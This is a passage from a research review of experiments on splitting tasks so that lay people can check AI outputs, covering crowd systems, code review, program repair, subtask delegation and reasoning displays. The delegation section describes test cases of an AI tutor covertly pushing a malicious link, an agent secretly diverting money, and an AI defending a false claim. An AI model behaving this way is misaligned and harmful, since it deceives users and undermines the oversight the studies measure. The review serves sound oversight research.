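3. Verify: more workers vote on the rewrites and reject any that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

Some paid workers do as little as they can, and others make needless changes to show that they have tried. In Find-Fix-Verify, other workers vote on each edit to filter out careless ones. Shortening a text this way took between 158 and 362 workers and from 44 minutes to eight hours. The shortened texts still had some grammatical errors and abrupt transitions. Voters were unlikely to catch the abrupt transitions, which are integration errors, because they judged each rewrite separately.

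Fixed stages also work poorly for some tasks. A designer has to foresee every kind of case, which is especially hard when a task has no single right answer. Story writing is hard to divide because each part depends on the others.

Some designers therefore let the workers do the splitting. In the Turkomatic system, workers kept dividing a task into simpler ones until another worker judged each piece to be worth a set price. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, splitting work while it is under way can produce poor instructions, mistakes that spread from one step to the next, and endless loops.

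### Reviewing one change or two

Programmers often check one another's changes before adding them to a shared program. Reviewers complain that submissions mixing unrelated changes are hard to follow. Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether separating the changes helps. The task is closer to the owner's situation than estimating or transcribing, because participants looked for mistakes in work they hadn't done.

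The 28 reviewers were 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. They reviewed changes to a small arcade game, about 100 lines across seven files, in which the researchers had planted three errors. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other reorganised existing code. Half the reviewers received both changes in one submission, and the other half received them in two. With 14 reviewers in each group, there were 42 chances to catch a planted error:

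| | One combined submission | Two separate submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Reviewers caught slightly fewer errors when the changes were split, but that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in suggestions and time. Only one of the 28 reviewers found the third error.

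The only clear difference was that the second group raised fewer false alarms. Of the problems that reviewers reported, 77% were real in the first group (20 of 26) and 94% in the second (17 of 18). False alarms matter because a reviewer who wrongly changes sound work can undo the benefit of checking, as the shop arithmetic showed. However, the result is based on only seven false alarms, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

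Splitting the changes seems to have reduced false alarms by encouraging reviewers to look at more context. In screen recordings, reviewers with separate submissions more often opened related files to see how the rest of the program used the code. One reviewer in the other group wrongly objected that a piece of code was used in only one place. Unlike this way of splitting work, factored cognition restricts what each person sees.

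An earlier study found that students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate. Di Biase and colleagues had expected a similar benefit, and suggest that it might still appear with larger changes. A programmer may be able to follow a hundred lines even when two changes are mixed together.

### From crowds to chains of model calls

Developers now build chains of small tasks for language models, in which the output of one call becomes part of the input to the next. These chains look much like the old crowd systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on crowd work and 39 on chains, then rebuilt three crowd systems with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones.

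One of the three sorted lists of objects into categories. When GPT-3.5 did this from a single prompt, 84% of its results left out at least one object, and it invented 51 objects across 129 attempts. The chain did neither, because an ordinary program put every object through the same steps. This kind of splitting prevents omissions when a complete list exists at the start. The owner could use it to make sure all 31,200 rows reach the forecast, but it wouldn't catch the omission of Easter, which isn't a row in her spreadsheet.

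Another system wrote short stories. Human raters preferred the chain's stories to those from a single prompt, by 112 votes to 88, but preferred the single-prompt stories for coherence (103 to 97) and plot (107 to 93). The margins are narrow, but two of the chain's stories had disjointed plots, and in one of these "she" referred confusingly to two characters.

Crowd workers and language models tend to make mistakes that look different. Poor crowd work is often easy to spot because it contains spam, off-topic replies or bad grammar. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt Soylent with GPT-3.5, the edits were mostly fluent, so checking grammar mattered less. But the model sometimes altered quotations, offered shorter versions of phrases that weren't in the text, or returned a longer version. The researchers had to add checks that the original system hadn't needed, which they wrote as ordinary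 code. A person who judged the edits by how well they read could easily approve an altered quotation. To catch the change, they would have to compare the quotation with the original, much as the owner compared the agent's figure with her own sum.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when every part comes from the same model. Suppose each of three workers has a 30% chance of missing an error. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. Three calls to one model may fail for the same reason, so the chance could be close to 30%. People share blind spots too, as the mechanics did, but a model checking its own work is an extreme case. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether models can check their own work, with some studies showing that they tend to agree with their own wrong answers. They suggest using a different model, asking about one specific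 fault instead of general quality, or replacing the model with a program where possible.

Crowd designers also had to pay for each piece of work, which gave them a reason to limit the number. The rebuilt Soylent made an average of 127 calls in under two minutes, and the object-sorting system made nearly 19,000 in about 44 minutes. Glancing at each of those 19,000 outputs for five seconds would take a person about 26 hours. When outputs are cheap, a system can produce far more than a reviewer can check, so someone has to decide which ones to show.

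Some crowd systems saved users' attention by showing them only the cases where workers disagreed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend borrowing more such ways of involving users, although they didn't test any with users. This method would need care with a single model, because if every call made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement and the user would never see it.

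## Experiments that gave lay reviewers a problem in parts

Programmers who reviewed two code changes separately raised fewer false alarms than those who reviewed them together, but caught no more errors. That code was written by other programmers, though, and two more recent experiments came closer to the shop owner's situation. In each, a model split either an AI-written program or a hard question into parts, people worked through the parts, and researchers scored the outcome against known answers, as in sandwiching. People repaired far more faults when the programs were split, but on the split questions, people and the model together got fewer answers right than people did alone.

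### Faulty programs rearranged into small functions

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems, which are short, difficult puzzles. A program solves one only if it gives the right output on every test in a hidden set. The researchers kept 30 problems on which GPT-4's program had failed. GPT-4 then rearranged each program into small functions, each with a name and a description of what it does.

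The rearranged program had to give the same outputs as the original on the tests, including the wrong ones, so the split changed the program's layout but didn't fix any errors. If eight attempts failed, the researchers used the original program.

The 30 participants were mostly college students, and all programmed in Python. The 11 "experts" could solve hard problems on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 "non-experts" could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones. Unlike the shop owner, who can't read code, they were non-experts only in comparison with the other group.

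### Measuring how much a split helps

Wen and colleagues didn't assume that smaller or tidier parts are easier to work with. They gave people different splits of the same program and tracked how many tests it passed as each person repaired it. They call the resulting score assistive value:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

The score is the area under a curve showing the share of tests the program passes over time. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone finds the bug, and 100% afterwards. If the split lets them find it 15 minutes into an hour, the score is 0.4 × 15 + 1 × 45 = 51. If they need 45 minutes, it is 0.4 × 45 + 1 × 15 = 33. A split scores well if people repair the program quickly and completely. The score also depends on who does the repair, because a strong programmer is fast with any version.

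After each repair, participants wrote down how the split had helped or hindered them. The researchers chose five pairs of splits in which one had scored much higher than the other and the comments explained why. They gave GPT-4 only these five pairs as examples in its prompt and did not retrain it. GPT-4 used the examples to criticise a first attempt at a split, rewrite it, and choose the best of several rewrites.

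When people saw two splits and chose one without doing the repair, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4 picked it 66.7% of the time without the examples and 78.1% with them. A designer who asks shop owners which of two forecast layouts looks clearer may therefore not learn which one helps them fix a mistake.

### More repairs in less time

The learned splits made a large difference to both groups:

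| | Original program | Learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Programs fully repaired by non-experts | 30.0% (9 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |
| Programs fully repaired by experts | 56.7% (17 of 30) | 90.0% (27 of 30) |

Non-experts with the problem split into parts did slightly better than experts without the split. Non-experts took 40 minutes to reach an average of 68% of tests passed without help, but only 12 minutes with the split, which made them 3.3 times as fast. The split made experts 2.4 times as fast.

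Two simpler ways of splitting the program helped less than the learned splits. One moved every condition and loop into its own function, and the other had GPT-4 split the program without the examples from human repairs. On problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes, splitting barely helped.

Some splits helped by making the program's assumptions visible. In one problem about doors, the program had a function for changing a single door, which showed that it treated each door separately. The doors in the problem affected one another, so people could see that the approach was wrong before reading the details.

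In another problem, the split put two special cases into functions called "check_zero_piles" and "check_same_piles". Seeing them listed together helped people realise that a third was missing. In contrast, Fischhoff and colleagues' mechanics mostly failed to allow for branches missing from a fault tree. The programmers had an advantage, however, because they knew the program was broken and were looking for the reason.

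That advantage limits what the experiment can show about oversight. As in Reppert and colleagues' work, people were repairing known faults, so the results don't show how often they would notice one. Every program was faulty, so the experiment also couldn't show how often people would reject a sound one by mistake. Wen and colleagues say they didn't test novices, non-programmers or the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook.

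In a test of error detection that used models in place of people, GPT-4 judged whether its own programs were correct. Splitting the task into parts raised its accuracy from 10% to 43% on one set of problems and from 27% to 63% on another. The 43% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### What has happened to the method since

Wen and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Code Llama, to imitate the learned splits. Its splits helped more than those GPT-4 made without the examples, so the method doesn't need the largest model. The researchers suggested trying the method with less skilled people and training the model further with rewards based on assistive value.

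No later study seems to have done either with human reviewers. Research on splitting programs has continued, but with a different aim. In *DecompRL* (2026), for instance, models learn to divide competition problems into functions so that models can solve them. A split that suits a model may not suit a person who has to find the mistakes, and assistive value was mainly meant to measure that difference.

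### Questions shared between a model and a person

The experiment with split questions ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Several of its researchers later worked on a follow-up, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The original used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a method called subtask delegation:

1. GPT-5-mini split a question into parts, answered each part and rated its confidence in each answer.
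2. If its confidence in a part was below 0.8, a person had to answer that part. They could comment on the other parts or leave them alone.
3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

The average question had 8.86 parts, of which a person answered 1.77 (20%). The model produced the final answer.

In the study, 420 people answered questions without help, and only 59 worked on split questions. The participants were online workers with more experience evaluating AI models than most people have. They had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, but they could search the web.

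The researchers tried delegation on 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and used 122 of these for the final comparison. They reported the results as percentages, but some groups of questions were so small that the numbers of correct answers are more informative. Unassisted and delegated answers are majority votes among three people's results:

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegation | Parts sent to people |
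|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| Whether an AI was behaving suspiciously (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 2.3–12.5% |
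| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

Overall, delegation got 29.5% right, compared with 35.2% for people alone and 37.7% for the model alone. Delegation scored lower only because of the questions about suspicious behaviour. On the other 105 questions, delegation got 36 right, people alone 34 and the model alone 32.

Percentages make the gains over people working alone look larger than they are. The 25-point gain on QuALITY is four questions, the 18-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is two, and the ten-point gain on FACTS Search is also two. The 41.7-point loss on GPQA is five questions. The correct answer in the GPQA set was always the first option, so people who favoured it would have scored well without knowing the subject.

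### A gain with almost no human input

The largest gain was on QuALITY, but people contributed very little to it. The researchers split 30 questions into parts, including some questions from pilot rounds, and only about one part in total needed a person's answer. GPT-5-mini answered the rest with high confidence.

Delegation also did no better than the model alone on these stories. Each got ten right, including two that the other missed. The gain over people alone therefore mostly reflects GPT-5-mini's greater accuracy in answering questions about long stories. People could have corrected its confident answers, but the researchers don't report how often they did. As far as the results show, this gain isn't evidence of human oversight.

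FACTS Search is a better candidate. Nearly half of the parts went to people. Delegation got seven questions right that the model alone had missed, and missed two that the model had got right. Many of these questions joined several facts, such as who started serving on a council in the year of some other event. People could look up each fact separately, and GPT-5-mini could combine them. On Humanity's Last Exam, both questions that delegation got right were obscure, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about textiles. Splitting turned them into searches.

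Even this experiment had no condition that isolated what people contributed, such as one in which GPT-5-mini split each question, answered every part and combined the answers by itself. If that had worked as well as delegation, the benefit would have come from the splitting alone.

The model got 76 of the 122 questions wrong, and these are the most important ones for oversight. People working alone answered 19.3% of them correctly, and those using delegation answered 20.5% correctly. That difference is far too small to show that delegation helped anyone correct the model.

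### When the split leaves out the question

Delegation produced no correct answers to the 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. For these questions, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten parts about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away, none of which were about the tutor's behaviour.

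In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini split the problem into 14 parts about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person. In a third case, an AI defended a false claim. The parts included checking that claim, but the ones sent to a person were about sources and other possible motives, not whether the AI was being deceptive.

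This is an extreme omission error, because the parts covered each conversation's topic but left out the question people were supposed to answer. The shop owner would face the same error if she asked whether she could trust her March forecast and the agent only had her confirm the date of Easter and the price of her chocolates.

The score of zero is odd, because guessing on yes-or-no questions would have got about half of them right. About a third of the transcripts in the full sets were innocent, so answering "not suspicious" every time should also have got some right, unless all 17 were deceptive. GPT-5-mini's combined answers may often have failed to address the question.

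For other questions, the split left out an essential step less obviously. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but didn't include a part for solving the puzzle. On GPQA, it sometimes answered every part with at least 90% confidence, sent nothing to a person, and was still wrong. The one GPQA question that delegation got right was about a chemical synthesis, whose sequence of reactions gave the split a natural order.

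GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor way to decide which parts people should see. On the tasks about suspicious behaviour, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People therefore had the least to review where the model was confident but wrong.

### Did participants see the model's answers?

The researchers contradict themselves on this point. They compared delegation with showing 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the whole question. Seeing those answers clearly improved people's accuracy when the model was right, but not when it was wrong, which suggests that people relied too much on the model. Delegation didn't show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that this was because participants answered the parts "without viewing model answers".

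However, their description of the screen says that each part came with the model's answer and a confidence label, green for confident answers and orange for parts that needed help, and the caption to their picture of the screen matches this. This description is much more specific than the other passage, so participants very probably saw the model's answers to the parts. The other passage may mean only that they didn't see its answer to the whole question. In either case, the experiment can't show what happens when people judge the parts before seeing any AI answers.

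### A second version that kept the goal in view

Shi and colleagues changed the method to address the missing question. Their version, which used Google's Gemini, stated the overall goal and explained why each part mattered to it. It could split unresolved parts further, and the person reviewed the final answer. Gemini answered each part several times, and its confidence was measured by the share of answers that matched. The screen showed high-confidence answers already filled in, and people could edit them.

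In July and August 2026, 416 people from the same kind of online pool answered 3,957 questions, some without help and others with one of two kinds of assistance. The questions covered facts, reasoning, bias, unsafe actions by AI agents and deception. Accuracy, again by majority vote, was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with the split. But where Gemini was wrong when it answered the question by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Per 1,000 questions, the reported rates work out roughly as follows:

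| | Right where Gemini was right (634 questions) | Right where Gemini was wrong (366 questions) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| People with the split | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With the problem split into parts, people gave 72 more correct answers where Gemini was right anyway, and 52 fewer where it was wrong. A company that looked only at the overall score might conclude that splitting had improved its oversight, although its reviewers were catching fewer of the model's errors.

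In a set of tasks for AI agents, people also recognised fewer unsafe plans with the split (84.9%) than without help (89.7%).

The filled-in answers probably contributed. In the largest set, on cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions the person was reviewing a fully completed form. Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to work with or without help, so some of the difference may come from who took part in each condition.

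### Why the programs were easier to split

Wen and colleagues would have rejected any rearranged program whose outputs changed, so they would probably have caught a split that lost an important step. GPT-5-mini's list of gardening topics didn't have to pass a similar test. A user can make a rough version of this check by asking whether correct answers to all the parts would settle the original question. In the gardening conversation, they wouldn't. None of these experiments tested whether people can make this check reliably.

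The programmers could also inspect any part of the program, and they had sample tests to guide them and control over the final version. In the original delegation experiment, the model decided which parts needed a person and wrote the final answer. This saved people a lot of work, but it meant the oversight depended partly on the model's judgement of its own weaknesses.

Finally, the programmers had relevant skills and knew they were looking for a mistake. Delegation often gave people parts of questions in fields they didn't know, with no sign of whether the model was wrong. The tasks and models also differed, so the experiments can't show which of all these differences mattered most. Better splitting alone might not have helped the online workers.

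### Questions for checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a simpler way of dividing up the checking. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and assigned each of them 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 gave an answer to each question with its reasoning. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online before giving a final answer.

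Half of the participants also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. For one Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included looking up the exact meanings of two verbs, which GPT-4 had translated as "cry" and "scream". Someone who knows no Lojban can check steps like these. The participants saw the full answer and made the final decision themselves, unlike those in the original delegation experiment.

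The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Ten others who did the research with no AI answer also scored 73%. Someone who accepted GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested checks likely to be useful. But whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, they thought at least one suggestion was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. So the lists usually offered a way to find the error, but people either didn't take it or didn't recognise what they had found. The less useful suggestions may also have taken time that people would have spent better on their own ideas.

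After doing their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion seem more reliable. Similarly, the shop owner could confirm that the agent added up March correctly, used the right date for Easter and labelled the chart properly, and then trust its growth rate more because those details were right.

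The lists did reduce how much confidence people gained in GPT-4's correct answers, but not in its wrong ones. They made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an initial group of 67 people, those with lists were also slightly less accurate. That difference disappeared in a later group, whose members earned a bonus for each correct answer.

### Another look at cross-examining the model

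Recchia and colleagues also taught 192 online workers some of the questioning habits that Bowman and colleagues' participants had developed without instruction, such as asking for individual facts first. Each worker answered four questions after talking to an older model, GPT-3.5, which had got one of the four wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. The workers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

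The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions, combined separate pieces of information, or both. Cross-examination can therefore expose errors, but Recchia and colleagues warn that it would work poorly on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

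They then re-examined Bowman and colleagues' data. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none. Much of the original benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the subject and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. People may have asked more about the harder questions, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that the extra messages misled them. But the finding weakens the case that splitting the questions made people and the model more accurate together than either was alone.

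Reading arguments for both options seemed to help people resist wrong answers. Half of the 192 people read the model's arguments for each option before the conversation. When the model's original answer was wrong, they were right more often than the others, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. An argument for the alternative gives people a reason to doubt an answer, whereas a list of checks on that answer keeps their attention on it.

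## Experiments that showed people the steps behind an answer

Recchia and colleagues gave people lists of checks showing what to look up, but presented GPT-4's own reasoning as a whole. Other researchers have split the reasoning itself into steps, and tested both showing people the steps and asking them to judge each one.

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*. Their 233 participants, online workers who mostly knew little about language models or fact-checking, each decided whether ten claims were true or false. GPT-3.5 had split each claim into three smaller ones, or sub-facts. For one claim about a trade agreement, the sub-facts were that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. A second model, flan-t5-xl, had judged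 each sub-fact using Wikipedia passages found by keyword search.

Half the claims were true, and the AI was right about seven of the ten. Everyone first gave an answer based on the passages, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their mind. The researchers collected the data in January 2024, with between 54 and 62 people in each of four groups:

1. **No steps:** people saw all the passages on one page, and later only the AI's final verdict.
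2. **Steps shown:** people did the same, but the final verdict came with the three sub-facts and the AI's answer to each.
3. **Steps judged:** people judged each sub-fact from its own passages before they saw any of the AI's answers.
4. **Evidence rated:** people judged each sub-fact and also rated how useful each passage was.

| | No steps | Steps shown | Steps judged | Evidence rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
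| Final answers that were correct | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| How often people kept a correct first answer when the AI wrongly disagreed | 73% | 47% | 65% | 46% |

The group that saw no steps did best, and copying the AI every time would have scored 70%. Showing the steps slightly raised agreement with the AI. He and colleagues call this rise significant in the text, but their comparison table lists only the drop in agreement among people who judged the steps. The last row shows a bigger change: people who started with the right answer were much more likely to give it up when the AI's wrong verdict came with steps.

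People who had to rate the evidence found the task more mentally demanding than those who didn't, and they judged the sub-facts less accurately. The rating was meant to make them read the evidence more carefully.

### Readier to reject, but no better at judging

He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. They also report how each group did on each claim, which makes it possible to check this. The averages below are calculated from those results and show the percentage of correct final answers:

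| | No steps | Steps shown | Steps judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five true claims | 75.2 | 69.3 | 62.9 |
| Five false claims | 66.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Seven claims the AI got right | 86.5 | 85.7 | 79.7 |
| Three claims the AI got wrong | 34.0 | 24.4 | 34.4 |

When people judged each step, they were about three percentage points more accurate on false claims than when they saw no steps, but about 12 points less accurate on true ones. They seem to have become more likely to reject any claim, since getting better at telling true claims from false ones should have improved their accuracy on both.

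The bottom row only partly supports the researchers' conclusion. On the AI's mistakes, people who judged the steps did ten points better than people who only saw the steps, but no better than people who saw no steps. That last comparison averages opposite results. Accuracy rose from 9% without steps to 26% with step-by-step judging on a false claim about a moth, but fell from 33% to 15% on a true claim about a luxury travel company. With only three claims that the AI got wrong, a different selection could easily have changed the results.

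Splitting claims into sub-facts may itself explain some of the extra rejections. A claim is true only if all three of its sub-facts are true, so wrongly doubting one of them is enough to make someone reject a true claim. The two groups that judged sub-facts got 73% of them right on average. If their mistakes were independent, they would judge all three correctly for only 39% of claims (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73), although they could still correct themselves at the end.

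Missing evidence probably added to the problem. For one true claim, about a Wampanoag chief who had served in the US Navy, the passages didn't contain enough to settle one sub-fact. 80% of people judged the claim correctly without steps, but only 50% did with them. People could mark a sub-fact as uncertain but had to call the whole claim true or false, and some apparently treated a lack of evidence as evidence against it. The shop owner would do the same if she struck out the market stall's sales because the agent couldn't show her the receipts.

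Some people were much better at judging sub-facts than others. He and colleagues split the people who judged steps into two halves by how well they judged sub-facts. The better half got 70% of the claims right, about the same as the group with no steps, while the other half got 58%.

The conditions were also easier than in ordinary use. The researchers drew 40 candidate claims, and one of the team checked GPT-3.5's splits by hand. They kept 15 claims whose splits were correct and used ten of those, so no participant saw a split that left out part of the claim. The sub-facts were also largely independent, which left little room for errors in combining them.

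### Marketing staff checking an AI's analysis

Wikipedia claims differ greatly from a sales forecast. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied people much more like the shop owner. Its participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly, and had no professional experience of programming or data science.

Each person read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. An open model, Llama-3.1-70B, had written and run the code, then described its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected these descriptions where they didn't match the code. Each analysis had at least one flaw known to the researchers, and participants listed any flaws they could find.

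Participants had good reasons to pay close attention. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes. They first had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who did best would earn a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay.

In the first survey, ten people read the analyses as ordinary paragraphs. They found a wide variety of real flaws, including technical ones, but only one person spotted many of these. Participants didn't find any flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. For example, the AI looked for the best levels of advertising and other spending only among levels the company had tried before. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more than it ever had, although seeing this takes no technical knowledge.

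Omissions were especially hard to spot. In one task, the AI had to explain sudden sales peaks on certain dates and didn't consider holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. The shop owner did better with Easter, but she was thinking about her own shop, while these participants were reading about a fictional company. Virk and Liu suggest that people might find more errors in their usual work.

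A second survey, of 18 people, presented the AI's decisions as separate steps with headings. This substantially changed the detection rate for only one flaw. The AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people who saw separate steps noticed this, compared with five of ten who read paragraphs in the first survey. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but a real effect is plausible because the mismatch with the request is easier to see when the step stands by itself.

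### Showing what else the AI could have done

Virk and Liu suspected that people accept an AI's decisions because they can't think of any others. So they included two alternatives to each step for half of the tasks in the second survey. For example, next to the method for measuring a forecast's error, participants could read about two others and their drawbacks.

The effect varied by task, and on three of the eight, people found more flaws without the alternatives. Four of nine people noticed the untested prices when the alternatives were on the screen, half as many as with the steps alone. The alternatives there were technical and the flaws were simple, so the extra text may have distracted people from the flaws. One marketing manager wanted less about methodology and more summary points and visual reports.

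On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, but these flaws had no direct connection to the alternatives. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general, and they call this early evidence.

The researchers counted the valid flaws people found, but not how often people objected to something sound. Some people did make this mistake. For example, one manager thought the AI should use more data to test its model than to build it, which is normally the wrong way round. Without a count of such mistakes, we cannot tell whether alternatives made people more discerning or just more critical.

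Alternatives might work better if they were described in terms the user understands. The owner might not get much from choosing between two error measures, but she could easily choose between "growth continues at 10%" and "some of last year's growth was a one-off". None of these experiments tested alternatives of that kind.

### Gaps are harder to see than contradictions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 online workers in the United States to compare how well people notice different kinds of error. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning came from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted one error in the rest by removing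 a needed step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers also varied whether the verdict matched the one that people had given when the collection of situations was put together. These are the percentages who reported an error:

| Reasoning | All cases | Verdict matched | Verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
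| Missing step | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

People mostly failed to notice the missing step, as the mechanics did with their incomplete fault tree. Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, a missing step leaves nothing in the text for the reader to identify as wrong. Some people may also have thought the step too obvious to need stating. Because nobody had to say where the error was, some of the 39% may have been objecting to something else.

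The last two columns show that people didn't judge the reasoning independently of its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, only 4% reported an error if the verdict matched, compared with 27% if it didn't. People may have believed they were checking the steps when they were partly checking the whole output. This is especially a problem for results that look right, like the owner's £21,700 forecast.

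People were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt" (41%) than when it used words such as "might" (50%). These figures seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so the confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors.

A second AI can help look for gaps, but it misses some and raises false alarms. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, which caught between 30% and 68% of the missing steps and between 70% and 94% of the contradictions. In a further test, a prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. The owner could use such a model for suggestions, as long as she can dismiss the bad ones.

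### Layouts that people like and layouts that help

Better presentation can help people catch visible errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school-level maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays that kept the problem next to the solution, listed the key numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

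Students identified the faulty step 66% of the time with ordinary text and between 79% and 85% of the time with the interactive displays, and they were no slower with the displays. Their accuracy in judging whether a solution was right also rose, from 74% to between 81% and 86%. This second gain is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%. Rejecting every solution is less help in finding the faulty step. But because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions.

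Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did measure false alarms. They recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. Three of the formats are the most relevant here:

| Format | People who preferred it overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors traced to the right step |
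|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The subproblem format is the closest to task decomposition. People were good at finding errors in it, but they also saw nonexistent errors more often than in any other format. Most people still chose it as the best format for locating errors. They were poor judges of what helped them, like the people in Wen and colleagues' study who couldn't pick the more helpful of two splits.

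These results don't show that plain text is best. Each percentage of false alarms or traced errors is based on fewer than 50 judgments. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare versions, which a normal user can't do.

In most of these tasks, a person could check a step against the problem on the screen, but many real tasks need outside information. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people trying to find faults in long AI reasoning complained that the text was repetitive and badly organised. They turned to web searches and their own knowledge.

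### An explanation or a link

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared outside sources with the model's own explanation. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. Theta didn't exist. The researchers had prepared its answers with GPT-4o and made half of them wrong, without telling participants how many. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

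| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Links | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases. The scores in the right-hand column are very low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people got wrong without help, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible.

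As in Shi and colleagues' second experiment, total accuracy can hide missed errors. If these figures held for other questions, people with explanations would get more answers right overall than people with links whenever the AI was right more than about 75% of the time, even though they would catch only about half as many of its mistakes.

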